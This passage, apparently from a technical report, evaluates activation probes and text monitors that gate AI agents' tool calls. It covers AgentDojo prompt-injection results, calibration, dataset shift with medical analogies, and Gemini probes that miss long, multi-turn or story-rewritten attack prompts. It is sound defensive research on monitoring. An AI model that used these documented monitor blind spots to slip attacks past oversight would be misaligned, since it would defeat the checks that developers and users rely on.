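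Both settings reached Gao's second level, added predictive value. Neither reached the third, partly because the tests were retrospective, using benchmarks whose results were already known, and nobody had set a minimum number of test cases in advance. Both settings also missed the required detection rate of 80% at both budgets. Gao acknowledges that this figure is a project rule, and missing it doesn't make a gate harmful. Gate B in the earlier examples had a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its net benefit was positive over a wide range of thresholds. The combined monitor for high-stakes text has a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate than Gate B.

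### The calibration failure on AgentDojo

For AgentDojo, Gao fixed the probe, the thresholds and the test plan before seeing any test results. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted each attack case ten times. Of the 82 usable cases in the final test, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, in which the agent carried out the planted goal. A case has a false alarm if the probe raised an alarm on any of its safe attempts, and a detection if the probe raised an alarm on any of its unsafe ones.

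The 31 cases with both outcomes count towards both rates, so these aren't ordinary false-alarm and detection rates. In such a case, the agent may have read the same text before a safe attempt and an unsafe one. The probe would then give both attempts the same score, and any alarm would count as both a detection and a false alarm.

At the 5% budget, the main probe, which reads the last token of the context, caught 2 of the 38 cases with unsafe attempts. A second version, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none, although it had the highest AUROC in this setting, 0.92. The comparison is slightly unfair because that AUROC is for individual attempts, whereas the detection rate is for whole cases. The main probe's AUROC for whole cases was only 0.80. With 38 cases, the 95% interval for a detection rate of zero also extends to about 9%. Still, a developer who picked the second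 version for its AUROC would have had a gate that stopped almost none of the unsafe cases at this budget.

At the 10% budget, detection was better, but the false-alarm rate was far over the limit. The main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text monitor and the combination each did so in 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probe's threshold would have produced about four false alarms on average, and the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, and the certificate covers only new cases from the same population as the calibration set. The text monitor also exceeded the limit, so the problem was not specific to activations.

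The number of attempts per case also seems to have affected the false-alarm rate. When Gao recalculated the thresholds and results using only the first attempt at each case, the false-alarm rates at the 10% budget were 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the combination. They were between 10.6% and 12.7% with three or five attempts, and reached 20% only with all ten. These were follow-up analyses on few cases, and the single-attempt results were erratic. The text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

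An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% budget, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall. A company that used agents mainly in Slack would have had nearly three times the false-alarm rate it had budgeted for.

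### Too few cases to set or test a threshold

In the web-agent setting, the same model worked in SuiteCRM, a customer-management application, and the monitors predicted before each browser action whether the task would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but the calibration data included only 23 independent kinds of task with legitimate runs, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. The method therefore set no threshold, and the gate never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as a failure to find a threshold rather than as a false-alarm rate of zero, which would be meaningless with the gate switched off.

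With 23 units, the weaker guarantee, which holds only on average, would have allowed a threshold at the highest score for a 5% budget and at the second-highest for a 10% budget. In each case, the true false-alarm rate would have had a little under a one-in-three chance of exceeding the budget. A developer might accept that risk for a gate that only sends calls to a reviewer, but such a threshold is a poor basis for blocking calls automatically.

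Test sets also need enough harmful cases. The plan for AgentDojo called for at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, and the test produced 38. For validating medical prognostic models, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that simulating the planned study gives a more reliable sample size than such rules of thumb. The number needed depends on how precise an estimate the evaluator wants. The main probe caught 20 of 38 cases at the 10% budget, and the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 36% to 69%. With 100 cases, the interval would extend roughly 10 percentage points either side of the estimate.

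### When AUROC falls and detection rises

In the refusal data, the probe with the higher AUROC performed worse at the threshold the gate would use. Gao retrained the probe to do well only on the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates below 10%, using the highest score in each unit. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

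This result was exploratory, found after the test data had been seen. A similar attempt to retrain for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so retraining for a particular budget does not reliably improve a gate.

### From alarm rates to net benefit

Gao didn't measure the effort of reviewing an alarm or the harm of blocking a legitimate action, so calculating net benefit from these audits requires supplying a threshold probability and a base rate. Reading the activations added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight.

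The AgentDojo false-alarm rate is also hard to apply to ordinary traffic, because every test case contained an attack. An attempt counted as safe if the agent didn't carry out the planted goal, and some users would want an alarm in those cases. The probe's false-alarm rate on tasks without an attack is unknown. Both prospective tests also used a single agent with 7 billion parameters and probes on one of its layers, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack.

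Suppose a developer nevertheless treats the AgentDojo rates as ordinary ones, with 1% of tasks ending in a successful attack and a threshold probability of 5%. The main probe's net benefit per task would then be −0.0045 at the 10% budget, which is worse than having no gate. At the 5% budget it would be 0.0005, equivalent to stopping 5 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 tasks with no false alarms. The probe raised no false alarms at this budget, but the test included only 75 cases that could produce one, and the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 4.8%. At that rate, the net benefit would be −0.0020, so the test can't show whether even the stricter gate would do more good than harm.

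## Calibration and whether a probe's score can be read as a risk

Gao set thresholds by ranking the scores of legitimate cases, which works whether or not those scores are probabilities. A threshold based on the harm from each kind of error requires calibration, which means that predicted risks match observed frequencies. The 5% threshold in the running example is a risk, so a developer can compare a probe's score with it only if about 5% of the calls that score 0.05 are unauthorised. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, and halving every score leaves that ranking unchanged.

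In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call calibration the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics. Medical researchers check it far less often than AUROC, although badly calibrated risks can lead doctors to treat the wrong patients.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before.

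Mean calibration compares the average predicted risk with the base rate. If a probe's predicted risks over 10,000 calls add up to 300 but only 100 of the calls are unauthorised, the probe overestimates risk threefold on average. This test is easy to pass, since a useless probe that gives every call a 1% risk would pass it on traffic with a 1% base rate.

Weak calibration also concerns the spread of the predictions. The evaluator fits a logistic regression to the outcomes, using the log odds of the predicted risk p as the only input:

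log odds of being unauthorised = a + b × log(p/(1 − p))

The slope b should be 1. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an observed 75%, and a predicted 10% to an observed 25%. Such predictions are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. The intercept a, estimated with b held at 1, should be 0. If it is −1, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an observed 3.9%. Ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the data used to fit it, so the evaluator needs new data to check calibration.

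A probe is moderately calibrated if the observed frequency of unauthorised calls matches the predicted risk at every level, so that 5 in 100 calls with a predicted risk of 5% are unauthorised. To check this, the evaluator plots observed frequency against predicted risk as a smooth curve, which should follow the diagonal. The curve can deviate from the diagonal even when the intercept and slope are perfect. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues suggest at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample would need about 20,000 calls to include 200 unauthorised ones. With less data, estimating only the intercept and slope is more realistic.

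Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of inputs. Suppose that half the calls scored at 5% are file reads, of which 1% are unauthorised, and the other half are payments, of which 9% are unauthorised. The average risk is 5%, so the probe can be moderately calibrated, but its score is too high for file reads and too low for payments. Nobody can check strong calibration for a probe that reads thousands of continuous activations, because no two calls are likely to have the same activation values.

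Van Calster and colleagues prove that a moderately calibrated model never has a lower expected net benefit than the better of the two default policies. Hoessly adds that moderate calibration is sufficient but not necessary, so a gate with miscalibrated scores can still be useful.

The guarantee applies when all calls share one threshold. If payments in the example had their own threshold of 7%, the gate would let through those scored at 5%, even though their real risk is 9%. A developer who sets a separate threshold for each tool should therefore check calibration for each tool.

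### How wrong risks reduce net benefit

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to measure how miscalibration affects net benefit. They generated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate and AUROC, calculated perfectly calibrated risks, and then distorted them by changing the intercept or slope. Net benefit fell every time, although the AUROC stayed the same.

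A model that overestimated risk could do worse than treating nobody when the threshold was above the event rate, and one that underestimated risk could do worse than treating everybody when the threshold was below it. A model whose predictions were too extreme could fail in both ways. Predictions that were too close to the average reduced the model's net benefit, but never below that of treating everybody or treating nobody. The losses were smaller when the model had a high AUROC or the threshold was near the event rate.

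When a gate has a 5% threshold and the base rate is 1%, overestimating risk is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, because it can make the gate worse than having no gate. Underestimation is more dangerous for database deletions, where the example threshold was 0.1%, because the developer might then do better to block every deletion.

An error in a predicted risk matters only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the gate's threshold. If the threshold is 5% and a call's true risk is 40%, the gate blocks the call whether the probe predicts 40% or 90%. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise reports that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration near the treatment threshold.

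Models with nearly the same AUROC can differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models for predicting cardiovascular disease. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771, while a version of the Framingham score had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men and the Framingham score would select 206. Van Calster and Vickers note that using the Framingham score was worse than treating nobody at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

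One model predicts whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer is benign. It was fitted to 150 Norwegian patients and tested on 315 in Indiana, where its calibration slope was only 0.53. Its net benefit was lower at thresholds up to 15% than that of treating every case as benign, and lower between 65% and 90% than that of treating none as benign. Recalibrating the model on the Indiana data removed both problems.

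### Correcting for the base rate

A probe trained on data with a higher share of harmful examples than real traffic will overestimate risk. A developer who knows the base rates in both can correct the scores with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a probe is trained on half harmful and half harmless examples, its scores are calibrated for that mix, and it gives a call a score of 0.9. In the training mix, the odds that a call with this score is harmful are 0.9/0.1, or 9. Because the two classes were equally common, a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely for a harmful call as for a harmless one. If 1% of real calls are harmful, the odds before seeing the score are 1/99. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9/99, which is a risk of 9/108, or 8.3%.

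To find the cut-off for a 5% threshold, the developer works backwards. A risk of 5% has odds of 1/19. Dividing by 1/99 gives 5.2, and odds of 5.2 correspond to a raw score of about 0.84. In general, where π is the base rate in real traffic and π₀ the base rate in the training data,

corrected odds = raw odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

The probe with normally distributed scores from the earlier example almost exactly matches gates A and B and has an AUROC of 0.965. Suppose its raw scores are calibrated for a balanced training set, but 1% of real calls are unauthorised.

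| Raw cut-off | Actual risk at the cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 99% | 44% | −0.0132 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 90% | 10% | 0.0038 |
| 0.84 | 5% | 74% | 2.7% | 0.0060 |

A developer who reads the raw score as a risk and blocks at 0.05 would stop 44% of legitimate calls and do much worse than with no gate. The common default of 0.50 gives gate A. Only the corrected cut-off achieves the probe's highest possible net benefit.

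The correction assumes that scores have the same distribution within each class in real traffic as in training. This assumption can fail if the training set lacked matched negatives. Suppose the share of legitimate calls scoring around 0.9 is three times as high in practice as it was among the harmless training examples. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, and the risk is 2.9% instead of 8.3%, so the gate should let the call run.

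On the log-odds scale, the correction changes only the intercept. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* applies this correction to predictions of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease. The researchers had oversampled the rare cases, and the number of aneurysms observed was only 5.4% of the number predicted. Changing the intercept made the two numbers equal and reduced the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. But the model still overestimated the highest risks, and at thresholds above 28% it was no better than treating nobody.

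### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If the scores are wrong even for the training mix, the developer has to fit a correction on labelled calls that were not used to train the probe. Three methods are common, and they differ in flexibility and in how much data they need.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the raw score s:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b × s)))

Platt scaling estimates two numbers, a and b, so a modest sample can be enough if it includes both unauthorised and legitimate calls. If s is already a log odds, Platt scaling corrects the intercept and slope described above. It can't correct a calibration curve with a more complicated shape.

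Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number T, so it needs the least data. A T above 1 pulls overconfident predictions towards 50%. Because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, this method can't correct for a change in base rate.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Within that constraint it can take almost any shape, but it needs enough examples in every part of the score range. If the sample happens to contain no attacks among the low-scoring calls, the fitted risk there is exactly zero. A gate would then let all such calls run, even deletions with a risk threshold of 0.1%.

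These three calibration methods don't make a probe better at separating unauthorised calls from legitimate ones. They also calibrate the scores to the base rate of the sample used, so a developer who enriched that sample with attacks still has to correct the scores for the base rate in deployment.

### What expected calibration error leaves out

Most machine-learning papers summarise calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps:

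ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its share of cases, so a bin with few cases has little effect on it. Suppose a probe gives 9,800 calls a risk of 0.5%, and 49 of them are unauthorised, as predicted. It gives another 200 calls a risk of 60%, but only 51 of those (25.5%) are unauthorised. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.345, or about 0.007, far below the 0.05 that researchers conventionally accept as good. Yet for a tool with a threshold of 50%, the gate would block 149 legitimate calls to stop 51 unauthorised ones, and its net benefit would be −0.0098.

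Errors can also cancel out within a bin. The thresholds of 0.1%, 2% and 5% all lie in the lowest of the ten bins, along with most of the traffic. Suppose a probe assigns a risk of 0.5% to 9,000 calls and 5.5% to another 1,000, for a predicted total of 100 unauthorised calls. If 80 occur in the first group and 20 in the second, the predicted total is correct and the ECE is zero. But a gate with a 5% threshold would block the second group, where the real risk is only 2%, giving a net benefit of −0.0032.

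Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. They prefer the Kuiper statistic, which adds up the errors in order of score and needs no bins. ECE is also biased upwards in small samples, because chance differences between predictions and outcomes count as errors. For a gate, the most useful check is a calibration curve that is detailed near the threshold.

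### Measurements on probes and guard models

Probes can be well calibrated on data similar to their training data. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes with a Brier score loss to predict whether a language model judge's verdict was correct. Across six models, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) on the correctness tasks in the main dataset was 0.018 to 0.075, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for the judges' stated confidence. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 0.010 on four kinds of text in a small analysis.

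The advantage disappeared on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. The probes' ECE there was 0.067 to 0.190, while the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007 to 0.078. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' cautious estimates. The judges were right more often on RewardBench, so a change in base rate probably contributed.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found much worse calibration in probes that predict whether a medical answer is correct. Across four models and four writing styles, the raw scores had an average ECE of 0.341, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. The probes had thousands of weights and only 800 training examples, so overfitting is a likely cause of the extreme raw scores. The corrected figures are harder to interpret because,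 with about 100 test examples in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance.

A probe can also lose its calibration while still ranking cases about as well. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will solve a maths problem. For Qwen3-4B, they trained one probe on English problems and another on the same number of problems spread over ten languages. On the nine languages other than English, the English and multilingual probes had similar AUROCs (0.729 and 0.741), but their ECEs were 0.125 and 0.043. The model solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili, so the same score could correspond to very different success rates. Platt scaling fitted to all the languages together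 reduced the English probe's ECE only to 0.099, because one curve can't correct errors that differ by language.

Text monitors have similar problems. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Four dedicated guard models, trained specifically to detect harmful content, were better calibrated on average. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that temperature scaling helped more when models judged responses, while adjusting for a model's built-in preference for one answer helped more when they judged prompts.

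Hu's results also show that an overall ECE can hide large errors on one class. Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 0.368, but its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, and it wrongly flagged 85% of the benign items. Some difference between the classes is unavoidable even with perfect calibration, but not one this large. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but missed 54% of harmful items.

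Temperature scaling changed none of the moderators' decisions, only because their cut-off was 50%. The best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a raw score of 1% into 38%. A gate with a threshold of 5% would allow that call before the correction and block it afterwards. The corrected score would still be wrong for traffic where harmful content is rare.

These studies mostly concern correct answers and harmful text, not unauthorised tool calls. The events they measure are also far more common than attacks in ordinary traffic, so even a low ECE is weak evidence that scores are calibrated for risks between 0.1% and 5%.

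### When a good cut-off is enough

A developer can avoid calibrating a probe's scores by trying every cut-off on labelled traffic and keeping the one with the highest net benefit. Calibration doesn't affect which calls a gate can separate, so a raw score works as well as a probability. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that choosing the best cut-off this way amounts to recalibrating the model.

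This argument holds for a gate with one fixed cost ratio and stable traffic. If either changes, the best cut-off changes too. The table gives the correct raw cut-offs for a probe calibrated for a balanced training set, assuming the scores within each class stay the same.

| Threshold probability | Base rate of 0.1% | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (database deletions) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
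| 5% (payments) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 10% (file reads) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

At a base rate of 1%, a single cut-off of 0.84 is right for payments but would let through many deletions that the gate should block. If the base rate fell to 0.1%, the normally distributed probe's net benefit for payments would be −0.0007 with the cut-off still at 0.84 and 0.0003 with it raised to 0.98. Escalation adds further cut-offs. At a base rate of 1%, the fallible reviewer's band of 1.6% to 15.8% corresponds to raw scores from 0.62 to 0.95, and both limits move whenever the cost of a review changes.

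A developer could search for each of these cut-offs separately, but every search needs its own labelled attacks, and few developers will have enough for each tool. With calibrated scores, the developer can calculate all the cut-offs from the base rates of attacks and the harm from each kind of error. Errors in those inputs will carry over into the cut-offs. If attacks are more common on payments than on file reads, each tool needs its own base-rate correction.

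Traffic can also change in ways that a base-rate correction doesn't fix. For one model that Mishra and colleagues tested, the cut-off that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. Small samples may explain some of that range, but a cut-off chosen on textbook prose could fail on clinical notes.

Paganelli and colleagues measured how much poor calibration worsens decisions made by comparing scores. Their system predicts how likely each of several models is to solve a problem and, when cost is ignored, sends the problem to the model with the highest score. With probes trained on English, it solved 80.8% of problems, fewer than the 85.9% solved by always using the best model. Platt scaling raised the success rate to 85.0% without changing any probe's AUROC, though the system also used expensive models more often. A gate would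 depend on calibration in the same way if it ranked calls to different tools by expected harm to decide which ones a reviewer should see.

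## Tests on new data and updated models

A developer sets a gate's cut-off on one sample of calls, then uses it on others, and may later replace the model whose activations the probe reads. New calls or a new model can push the false-alarm rate far from its target, even if the ranking of calls stays almost intact. Hospitals have a longer record of this problem because many use risk models that someone else built on other patients.

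### Four things that can change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The simplest kind is a change in the inputs. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 2% of ordinary office calls and 32% of calls made during security work, which looks more like an attack. If security work makes up 10% of legitimate traffic, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If its share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 14%, even though the rate for each kind of work is unchanged. With a detection rate of 80%, a base rate of 1% and a threshold probability of 5%, net benefit falls from 0.0054 to 0.0007.

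The base rate can also change. If attacks become rarer but look the same, the Bayes' rule correction described earlier is enough.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is harder to correct. For example, if a company withdraws its permission to share files with a contractor, a call that was legitimate last week is unauthorised today. A base-rate correction moves every score in the same direction, but the new rule affects only some calls.

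When a developer updates the monitored model, the probe's inputs also shift, because the same text then produces different activations. In the first section's example, the activation vector (2, −1, 0.5) gave a score of 0.5. Suppose an update adds (0.5, 0, −0.5) to every activation. With the old weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, every score rises by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The example's score goes from 0.5 to 1.1, and its logistic output from 0.62 to 0.75. AUROC stays the same because all scores rise equally, but some legitimate calls that were just below the cut-off are now above it. An update can also rotate or stretch the activations, which changes the ranking too. A separate text monitor avoids this problem because an update to the agent affects it only through what the agent writes.

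The nearest medical equivalent to updating the language model that a probe reads is changing the measuring equipment. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a medical prediction model built on crude measurements can predict worse when it is given more careful ones. Similarly, an old probe can work less well on a more capable language model.

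### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and can raise an alert each time, much as a probe can at each of an agent's tool calls.

In 2021 researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

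By these counts, about 12.1% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 5.4% of the others. Acting on the alerts was therefore better than acting on everyone or on no one only when the threshold was between 5.4% and 12.1%. Even this range overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors had already spotted many of the cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 patients it flagged. An evaluator of a gate should likewise ask how many of the attacks it catches would have got past the existing safeguards.

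Epic had reported better results for its sepsis model. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Two evaluators who disagree about which tool calls count as unauthorised could also reach different verdicts on the same probe. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its high scores may have reflected what doctors already suspected.

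Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A follow-up study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If the same holds for agents, a probe may do worse where attacks are more common.

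In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each site, the study used the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

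| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The old version of the sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every site. But even after local tuning, the cut-off needed to catch the same share of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

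### Calibration usually fails before ranking does

The Epic studies compare hospitals, while other studies follow a model over time. The studies over time tend to find that the model keeps ranking patients well but its predicted risks become inaccurate.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) reports on models built from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a predicted risk of 10% should have become 8.1%. But patients also became older, and more had a history of cancer or diabetes.

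*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, found less calibration drift in random forests and neural networks than in regressions. Most probes are regressions, but their inputs are activations rather than medical records, so this is only weak evidence for choosing a more complex probe.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Patients had become riskier by the model's criteria while surgery and anaesthesia had improved, so the same score corresponded to a much lower risk. The model's AUROC fluctuated between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

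Miscalibration doesn't always change decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found calibration shifts in models for delirium and sepsis, but decision curves showed no loss of clinical usefulness. If a probe's calibration has shifted, its developer should therefore recalculate net benefit before deciding whether to replace the probe.

### Why one successful test is not enough

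Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. A single external test shows how the model performs in one setting during one period. They question journals that require "an external validation" with every new model, since researchers can meet that requirement by reporting only the setting where the model did well.

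Their clearest example is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which other researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The averages alone would have given a hospital little idea of what to expect from the model. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the range to expect in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied far more, and actual deaths in a new group could be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

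AUROC can fall on new data because the cases are more alike and so harder to rank, even if the model still works. Across 104 models of cardiovascular risk, the median AUROC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.64 on data from clinical trials. About a third of that fall arose because the trial patients were more alike. A probe's AUROC may fall for the same reason when an evaluator moves it from a mixed benchmark to traffic in which most calls are similar.

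A random split of one dataset can also hide a shortcut. One neural network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and similar characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on details such as the scanner model. The network had apparently relied on which patients doctors sent to which scanner. Testing it at a new hospital with different scanners would have exposed this, just as testing a probe on new tools or task templates would expose a similar shortcut.

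Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistent results from dozens of varied settings would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. They recommend testing a model locally before use, then monitoring and updating it. For a gate, a local test is one on the developer's own tools and users, with the version of the model that the agent runs.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues studied how probes perform when the context gets longer, a change that agents are likely to encounter. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold, so they trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. They chose each probe's cut-off to minimise the weighted error described earlier, using validation data that contained no long prompts.

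An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% and 99%.

Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmful passage is such a small part of them. Suppose the passage has 500 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average score is 1.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, typical of the long prompts in the study, it is about −1.0, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Attention weights reduce this dilution, but the many irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

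Taking the highest-scoring token instead of an average avoids the dilution but can cause more false alarms on long prompts, which have more tokens that could score high by accident. Long tasks likewise give a gate more chances to raise a false alarm. One probe of this type caught all the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further experiments, a probe that computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

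| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-token probe with 20 attention heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
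| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Most of the damage was therefore avoidable without training on long examples. But the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model used as a text monitor, missed 55% of long attacks.

The attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks, yet its weighted error over all the tests was 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe. The gap is this small because false alarms on ordinary prompts dominate the average. A developer who compared only the two averages might not notice the failure on long attacks.

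The two-threshold cascade described earlier sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the selected probe alone, although the margins of error were wide. Such a cascade can't catch an attack that the probe scores very low, because the system allows that prompt without consulting the language model. A cascade built on the plain attention probe could therefore still miss many long attacks.

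The study covers users' prompts, not tool calls. An agent's context also fills up with documents and tool results, so dilution is a plausible problem for a pre-action probe that averages over the context. A probe that reads only the last token avoids this averaging, but the Gemini results don't establish whether its scores stay reliable late in a long task.

### False alarms on other harmless inputs

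The threshold can fail on short prompts too, if the harmless examples used to set it differ from those the monitor is later used on. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. They then applied it to the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which resemble dangerous requests. The false-alarm rate was 27%, and it was 31% for a probe trained on one model and transferred to another. Both probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones very well, with AUROCs of about 0.97 or 0.98 on XSTest.

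XSTest is meant to be difficult, and few users send mainly prompts like these. If such prompts made up 3% of harmless traffic and the rest behaved like the calibration data, a false-positive rate of 31% on them would raise the overall rate only from 5% to about 5.8%.

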